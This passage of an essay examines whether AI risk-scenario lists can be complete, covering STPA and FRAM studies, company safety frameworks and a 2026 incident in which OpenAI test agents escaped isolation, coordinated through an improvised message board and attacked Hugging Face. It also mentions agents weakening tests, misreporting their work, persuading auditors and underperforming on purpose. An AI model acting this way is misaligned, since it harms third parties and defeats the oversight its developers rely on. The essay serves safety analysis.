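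Even this limited coverage requires many probability estimates. If one variable depends on five others with three states each, the analysts need a separate set of probabilities for each of 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

### Unsafe commands around an AI agent

Some researchers doubt that they can put useful probabilities on a loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system. They have turned to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and their causes, because it does not require probabilities.

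*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) studies an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might try to leak the company's secret code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for the same situation. STPA did not discover the 18 hazards Mylius started with; he assumed that somebody had already identified them by studying the possible threats.

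STPA added reasons why the safeguards might not work. Mylius followed one hazard through four unsafe control actions and found technical, human and organisational causes. A safeguard might have a software fault that nobody notices because nothing checks whether the safeguard worked. The agent might persuade a human auditor to trust it. Security staff might lack the authority to stop a valuable project or delay because of commercial pressure.

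These findings would improve a safety case that focused on the software, but they do not show that STPA finds more than other methods. The earlier safety case was a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius did not try another method on the same agent. He accepts that other systematic methods might have reached similar results.

He derives his constraints on the agent by negating the hazards. For example, "the agent transmits sensitive data" becomes "the agent must not transmit sensitive data". The constraints therefore don't cover anything that the original 18 hazards left out. The success scenario that Haimes derived from a list of risks has the same limitation.

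In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a coding agent at a typical AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. They first identified six losses, as STPA requires, and then eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards no longer match what the AI model can do. They also used STPA to identify a scenario in which a command to shut down the agent is correct but arrives too late, because a warning took too long to reach the people responsible or they took too long to decide.

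They also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident when nothing has failed. For example, managers might grant a few more exceptions to the agent's restrictions, remove alarms that rarely go off, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while the agent produces more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken every check at once. In terms of S₀, the system as a whole leaves its corridor even though each activity stays within its own.

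FRAM can also miss scenarios because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this makes it poorly suited to an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to avoid detection. An analyst who relied on FRAM alone would have little reason to list such a scenario.

### What the lists leave out

None of these research groups claims to have listed everything. They differ in what they do about the remainder.

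| Analysis | Allowance for unlisted scenarios | What its authors say about coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Repeated reassessment and an "ample buffer" | Nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm |
| Murray and colleagues | The nine scenarios include no row for other attacks | The risk space is too large to model every scenario in detail |
| Mylius | None in numerical form, since the analysis has no probabilities | The example demonstrates the method on a few selected items |
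| Carlucci and colleagues | None in numerical form, since the analysis has no probabilities | The results are candidates, and other analysts would probably find different hazards |

A buffer can serve as a residual category only if someone quantifies it. If assessors estimate the listed risk at 10 units and add a buffer of 5, they implicitly claim that a third of the total risk is unlisted. Stating that share would let critics ask for the evidence behind it, as Kaplan and Garrick wanted.

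Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues consider such estimates useful for comparing safeguards but less suitable for deciding whether a system is safe enough. They add that nobody has objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

An incomplete list of scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk only if the analysts have not overestimated the risk from the listed scenarios, counted some of them twice, or left out ways of recovering, such as the rescue at Browns Ferry.

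Using AI to write the lists is a newer source of error. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest loss scenarios and group them, then warned that this could skew which scenarios they considered. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using language models' suggestions as long as people select from them, and Mylius expects systematic methods to make such help more practical. Searches could then take much less work, but agreement between teams could also become less informative, because teams that ask the same model for ideas are no longer searching independently.

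### An agent in a company's software repository

The agent that edits a company's software shows how far Kaplan's own procedure can go. The company keeps its code in a repository, a store that records every change. An analyst might write S₀ for one invented task like this:

> An engineer asks the agent to fix a bug a customer reported. The agent works only on that bug and changes only the files it needs to. The bug is gone, the tests pass, and the agent explains its changes accurately. A second engineer checks the code before the company releases it. Nothing else that customers rely on has changed, and no confidential code or data has left the company.

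Each condition suggests at least one departure.

| Condition in S₀ | Departure | One way it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works only on the bug | It takes on another task | An outsider hid instructions in the bug report |
| It changes only the files it needs to | It changes other files | It removes a security setting that looks redundant |
| The bug is gone | The bug remains | It weakens the test that revealed the bug |
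| The explanation is accurate | The explanation is misleading | It reports a test that it never ran |
| A second engineer checks the code | The engineer approves it unchecked | The agent's explanation sounds convincing |
| No confidential material leaves | Code or data leaves | The agent pastes code into a public website to get help |

The conditions for S₀ have to be jointly sufficient. If the analyst had required only that the tests pass, an agent could satisfy S₀ by weakening a test, without fixing anything.

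The analyst can also partition all harmful changes by when somebody stops them. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes a year and 50 are harmful. Reviewers stop 90 per cent of these before release, and the company reverses 80 per cent of the rest before they do serious damage.

| Category | Changes per year |
|---|---|
| Stopped before release | 45 |
| Released, then reversed in time | 4 |
| Released and not reversed in time | 1 |
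| All harmful changes | 50 |

These categories cover every harmful change, whatever its cause. They also make it easy to see the gradual weakening that Carlucci and colleagues describe. If busier reviewers stop only 80 per cent of harmful changes and slower monitoring lets the company reverse only 60 per cent of the rest, the number not reversed in time rises from one to four. But the partition doesn't help analysts discover why a change might be harmful. The figure of 50 also comes from the agent's past work, so it may be badly wrong when that work changes.

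The agent's work is likely to change, because the company wants it to take on new tasks. On Monday the agent fixes the bug, and on Friday an engineer asks it to delete old customer accounts. Deleting those accounts on Monday would have been a serious departure from S₀, but on Friday it is the task. The analyst could write an S₀ for each task, but engineers think of new tasks every day. A general condition, such as "the agent does what the engineer wants", covers all of them, but the analyst must then work out what the engineer wants, including things the engineer has not thought to mention.

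An agent that can write and run code may also add state variables by itself, whereas the cooling tank kept the same few until somebody installed new equipment. The agent might start a program that keeps running after the task is finished, or connect the repository to an outside service. The analyst may not know that the new variables exist.

The ways people use the software are open-ended too. S₀ requires everything else customers rely on to stay the same, but the company may not know what they rely on. One customer may have built a billing system around a quirk that the agent treats as a bug and fixes. If a hospital uses the same software, the consequences depend on how its staff use it, which neither the agent nor the analyst can see from the repository.

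Over time, the agent can also change the standard by which people judge its work. Carlucci and colleagues describe how its code, tests and explanations accumulate in the repository until they become part of what reviewers regard as normal. If the agent consistently overlooks one kind of security weakness, its tests may miss it too. A later change can then match the rest of the code and pass every test, but depart from the S₀ that the engineers would have written before they began using the agent. Keeping a separate set of tests that the agent cannot edit would help, as long as people keep it updated.

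The company can make S₀ much easier to write by restricting the agent. If the agent may only correct spelling in the instruction manual, and cannot run programs or use the internet, an analyst has a reasonable chance of listing the important departures from S₀. But the agent could then do only a small part of the work the company wanted it for.

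## Whether an AI risk model can claim a complete scenario set

A company can keep its list of risk scenarios short by limiting an AI agent to a narrow task, such as correcting spelling. The developers of the most capable AI models sell them for almost any use, but they still have to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and regulators have begun to ask how they decide.

### What developers promise

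The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with its AI Act. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Under the chapter's first commitment, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, developers adopt a framework for ensuring that the systemic risks from their models are acceptable. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers identify the risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, and add safeguards until every identified risk is acceptable.

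The commitment covers the risks a model poses, but the procedure covers only the risks somebody has identified. A developer could follow every step and still release a model with an unacceptable risk that nobody had thought of.

The Code reduces this gap by requiring every developer who signs it to assess four specified risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers must also list other risks their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and determine which are systemic. This second requirement leaves the set of risks open, but it doesn't create a residual category like the one Kaplan and Garrick proposed, because a risk enters the assessment only after someone has named it.

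The companies' own frameworks are more selective. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. Analysts must be able to identify a causal path to severe harm and to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A scenario nobody has thought of fails the first criterion because nobody can identify its causal path.

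OpenAI also publishes the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), its public summary for the EU Code and a similar Californian law. Anthropic writes that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is "not designed to be comprehensive" and concentrates on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most. Google derives the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm.

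| Framework | Risks it tracks | What happens to other risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Five "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet the criteria, with periodic reviews |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control | A general process for identifying risks |
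| Anthropic | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Regular Risk Reports must give the criteria for choosing which threats to assess |
| Google | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Continuing research into whether other areas could produce severe harm |

The four frameworks list different risks. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the remedies lay with society. However, OpenAI includes manipulation in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements. Both companies deliberately excluded a named risk, and a regulator can question those decisions. None of the four frameworks gives a figure for the risk outside its categories.

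All three companies revised their approach in 2026. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July. In April, Google added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the *Preparedness Framework*. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

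### An argument with four premises

None of these companies claims to have a complete list. A developer who wanted to make that claim, in the practical sense that nothing missing would change the decision, would have to defend an argument like this:

1. **Sufficiency:** if everything in the description of success holds, no unacceptable harm occurs.
2. **Coverage:** the categories, including a residual category if there is one, contain every departure from that description.
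3. **A small residual:** the risk from scenarios that nobody has examined is too small to change the decision.
4. **Stability:** sufficiency, coverage and the small residual all remain true as the models, their tools and their users change.

If all four premises are true, the list is complete enough for the decision. If a residual category makes the list cover every scenario by definition, this conclusion depends mostly on the premise that the residual is small.

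Sufficiency depends on which harms count. The company frameworks have no written success scenario, but their definitions of severe harm imply one, in which no such harm occurs. An accident that killed 500 people would fall below the threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* but well above the one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI can defend both thresholds because it says that other safety work deals with smaller harms. A developer can therefore satisfy this premise by naming the harms in advance, as long as nobody later reads the claim as covering others.

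Coverage is harder to defend without a residual category. Suppose hundreds of hospitals use the same model to check prescriptions, and it misreads the dose of one drug in the same way everywhere. More than 50 patients die before anyone notices. Nobody attacked a computer, built a weapon or manipulated the public, and the hospitals could have switched the model off at any time. The accident is severe under the 2026 definition but doesn't clearly belong to any of its four categories. A fifth category for widespread errors would cover this case, but someone would have to think of such a case before adding the category.

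### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real incident is a better test of a scenario set than an invented one, as long as the comparison uses documents written before the incident. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and had fewer safeguards than released products. They got around the isolation, left messages for one another on a shared internal service, and searched other companies' computers for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cites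 the research institute METR.

As with Three Mile Island, whether this scenario was listed depends on how closely an entry has to match. "Loss of control" covers the incident, but it would also cover thousands of incidents that never happened, so listing it deserves little credit. A stricter standard is to count an entry only if someone reading it beforehand could have worked out what to test or protect. The table uses this standard to check the two public frameworks from before July 2026 against each part of the incident.

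| Part of the incident | Closest earlier entry | Listed? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gets past the controls that isolate it | Models that could bypass safeguards such as "sandboxing or monitoring services" | Yes |
| It carries out an attack that no person directs | A research category for long sequences of undirected actions, with a cyberattack as the example | Yes |
| Agents that should work separately join forces | Models that collude with the models overseeing them | Only loosely |
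| The attack is a way of cheating on a test | Evading a developer's controls | Only under a broad heading |
| It happens while the developer is measuring dangerous capabilities | Safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | No |

OpenAI had therefore listed the most important step, escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), more than a year earlier. The *Preparedness Framework* warned that a model capable of this could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all other risks. OpenAI had not publicly listed the combination of many agents cooperating to attack an outside company during a safety test.

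This reading does not rely only on hindsight, because an outside reader had noticed the relevant entry without knowing what would happen. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post comparing the 2025 version with its predecessor, praised the company for prominently including the risks of misaligned models during internal use. The post also raised doubts about the thresholds for cyberattacks and the safeguards against misalignment.

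The design of the test environment supports the same conclusion, although the evidence dates from after the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI says the network controls were meant to address uncontrolled outgoing connections, prohibited destinations and limited visibility into what models did on the network. The designers had evidently considered that an agent might try to reach the internet. Their list does not include agents leaving notes for one another inside the network.

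OpenAI also had warnings. One of its teams saw agents using the improvised message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the evaluation but decided not to stop it. When a related failure led to a security investigation on 5 July, the leaders in charge, who could have acted on the scenario, did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though others at the company already knew of it.

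OpenAI made the problem worse by concentrating its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, such as training its leading models and using them internally. It acknowledges that the monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. Because OpenAI gave less attention to work it judged less dangerous, it was less likely to discover that this judgement was wrong. Filtering a scenario list carries the same risk.

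Writing a success scenario for the test might have helped. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no known solution. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident, and that agents rarely gave up. A success scenario would have to cover what an agent does when it cannot solve the task. If the scenario requires the agent to stop and report failure, an agent that keeps trying increasingly risky methods departs from it long before reaching another company's computers.

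One incident cannot show how often lists omit such scenarios, especially when it was chosen because it was serious. Most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew also comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but almost all their data covered a single week, and their agreement with the company excluded other questions.

### What an estimate of the residual would need

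The premise that the residual is small needs evidence about scenarios outside the list. For a chemical plant, analysts could draw this evidence from years of operation, similar plants and incident records sorted by type. AI developers would need an equivalent of each.

The first requirement is a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks agents have carried out with access to particular tools. If a developer has run a million such tasks without any event outside its list, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 0.5 unlisted events per million tasks, because it in effect adds half an event to the record. If customers run 100 million tasks the following year, the developer should expect 50 unlisted events. Developers hope for rapid growth, but a clean record is reassuring only if future use is not much greater than past use.

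The population of systems also has to be stable. If only 10,000 of those million tasks used a model similar to next year's, the expected number of unlisted events would rise from 50 to 5,000. These figures illustrate how little a short record can establish about a new model, but neither is a forecast.

When AI incidents are sorted by type, it can be unclear what counts as one incident, a problem that seldom arises with reactors. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face counts as a separate incident of the same type, no type has been seen exactly once, and the estimate is 0. If the whole attack counts as one incident, the estimate is 1/1, or 100 per cent. The second way of counting is more sensible because the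 agents shared their discoveries and so did not act independently, but one incident is too small a sample to give a useful estimate.

Public collections of AI incidents cannot currently fill the gap. They rely heavily on news reports, so they leave out most near misses and do not record how many tasks ran without trouble. An estimate based on them would partly measure what journalists choose to report. There was no public report of the agents' message board before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, although OpenAI's systems contained records of it from May onwards.

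Better incident reporting could help. The law firm BCLP notes that developers who sign the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. However, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found some of the new reporting processes underdeveloped. A draft of the Code asked developers to describe the chain of events and analyse the root causes, but the EU had not explained how to do this analysis. If every company describes causes in its own way, nobody can tell whether two reports concern the same type of incident.

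A developer is better placed than the public to assess how complete its scenario list is, because it has logs of every run. It could freeze the list, choose one kind of evaluation, and have reviewers sort everything the monitors flag over the next month. With enough independent incidents, the Good–Turing method could then estimate the probability that the next incident will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate would cover only misbehaviour the monitors can detect, and mostly minor incidents rather than catastrophes.

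### Keeping the claim true

The frameworks include rules for updating an assessment. Anthropic publishes a new Risk Report every three to six months, each with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Google repeats its full assessment for a new version of a model if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold.

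These rules work best when changes arrive as new versions of a model. At OpenAI, some of the important changes happened within a training run, as agents became more likely to communicate without permission and to probe the limits of their environment. The agents also changed the environment by turning a software distribution service into a message board. The company repaired that service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI reports that on 8 July agents created a new message board and reached the internet again, so a claim that the repairs had closed the known routes out would have held for about a day.

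Since then, OpenAI has relied more on watching for departures as they happen. It describes automated monitors that look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

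This reduces the need to predict every route, since a monitor can detect data theft however the agent carries it out. But the monitors also cover only a list of targets, so they could miss an agent that causes harm without doing anything that looks like theft, intrusion or sabotage, as in the example of the misread prescriptions. Stability therefore remains the hardest premise to defend for a model with many tools and users.

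### When a missing capability makes the list unnecessary

Some safety arguments don't need a complete list of scenarios. If every route to a harm requires a capability the model lacks, the model cannot cause that harm by any route, including those nobody has thought of. Rasmussen's team made a similar argument about nuclear reactors, that a large release of radiation requires the fuel to melt.

The reasoning can be made exact. Let H be the event that the model contributes to a particular harm, and C the event that it has the capability in question. Then

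P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not C) × P(H | not C)

If a harm H can occur only when the model has a capability C, then P(H | not C) is zero and P(H) cannot be greater than P(C). Testers who estimate a 2 per cent chance that the model has the capability can therefore conclude, without listing any scenarios, that the chance of the harm is at most 2 per cent.

The conclusion is sensitive to the word "necessary". Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that the harm could happen by some route that does not need the capability. The upper bound becomes

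0.02 + (0.98 × 0.03) = 0.0494

or about 5 per cent. More than half of this comes from routes that the capability tests did not address.

Google uses a version of this argument. It considers a model acceptable if the model is below every capability threshold, because such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. But Google sets its main thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths to harm and finding the smallest set of capabilities they require. An unforeseen path might require fewer or different capabilities, so the argument still depends on a list of foreseen paths.

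For example, a thief who finds a working password can carry out a serious cyberattack without being able to discover new flaws in software, so an analyst would be wrong to assume that every such attack requires that ability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined newly discovered flaws with login details that people had left exposed online.

A capability that each agent lacks may also be available to a group. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of making each one. The chance that a given agent makes all three is one in a million. If 1,000 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 0.1 per cent. If they share what they find, the group only needs somebody to make each discovery, and the chance is

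(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)³ ≈ 0.9999

This calculation is only an illustration, because the real agents' discoveries were not independent. But OpenAI did find that sharing work and computing power let the agents do much more than an individual agent might, which testing one agent at a time could miss.

Even if a capability is necessary, testers have to show that the model lacks it. Passing a test for a dangerous capability shows that a model has it, but a model that fails may do better with different instructions, better tools or more time. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas ruling out a capability requires an upper bound. The company also lists the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms in safety tests. Testers can add a safety margin, but to choose its size they have to judge how much of the model's ability their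 tests missed.

A safety argument for OpenAI's most capable models can no longer rest on their inability to carry out cyberattacks. In 2025 the company wrote that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September 2026 the company rated its Astra model "Critical", meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's claim that the model helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system.

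Anthropic expects arguments about sabotage to change in a similar way. It writes that the case for safety may at first be simple and rely heavily on what models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects that the case will probably need other evidence, such as monitoring and restrictions on access.

The argument remains useful for less capable models, and for harms that require something outside the model. Anyone who builds a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, however good their advice. OpenAI lists access to this material among the physical barriers to such weapons. The requirement comes from physics, so it applies even to routes no one has listed, and governments can guard the material without knowing what an AI system might suggest. But the requirement applies only to routes that involve building a weapon. A model that helped provoke a nuclear war by deceiving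 officials would need no fissile material, because the weapons already exist.

Access to the outside world is another promising requirement. An agent cannot break into another company's computers during training without a direct or indirect connection to them. This is nearly true by definition, so it covers routes nobody has listed. In July, the claim that no such connection existed was wrong, because the isolated agents could reach a service that was itself connected to the internet. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its leading models without any live internet access, and has its strongest models continually try to escape. It also says that nobody should rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. Isolation does not protect against an agent that writes faulty code that people later install elsewhere.

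### Claims for a stated use and period

A developer can also make a narrower claim, that the scenario list is complete enough for one version of the model, with named tools and permissions, doing a particular job until a fixed date. The claim would lapse earlier if the version, tools, permissions or job changed.

This helps with all four premises. A sufficient description of success is easier to write for one job, and fewer departures from it are possible. The records also come from systems that resemble one another, so they are better evidence about the residual. A rule for when the claim expires replaces the stability premise, so nobody has to predict how the model will change. The coverage date in Anthropic's Risk Reports already limits a claim in time, although each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and therefore a vast range of uses.

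The expiry rule works only if somebody notices the change. Staff can record a new version or a new tool, but an agent may change its surroundings without telling anyone, as the agents did when they built their message board. The company would need a check that the agent cannot influence, such as a separate record of every connection into or out of the test environment. It would also need to give someone the authority to stop the work when the record shows something outside the description, since OpenAI had the alert on 27 June but let the evaluation continue.

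The drawback is that the developer can no longer offer one assurance for everything customers do. A hospital that wants a model to check prescriptions could get a claim for that use, supported by its own trials and records, and a bank could get another for its use. But nobody could write a claim for every use of a model when millions of people use it for purposes they never disclose. The developer would have to base its assurance for that model on limits that apply to every user, such as which tools the model can operate and how much it can do before a person has to approve the next step.
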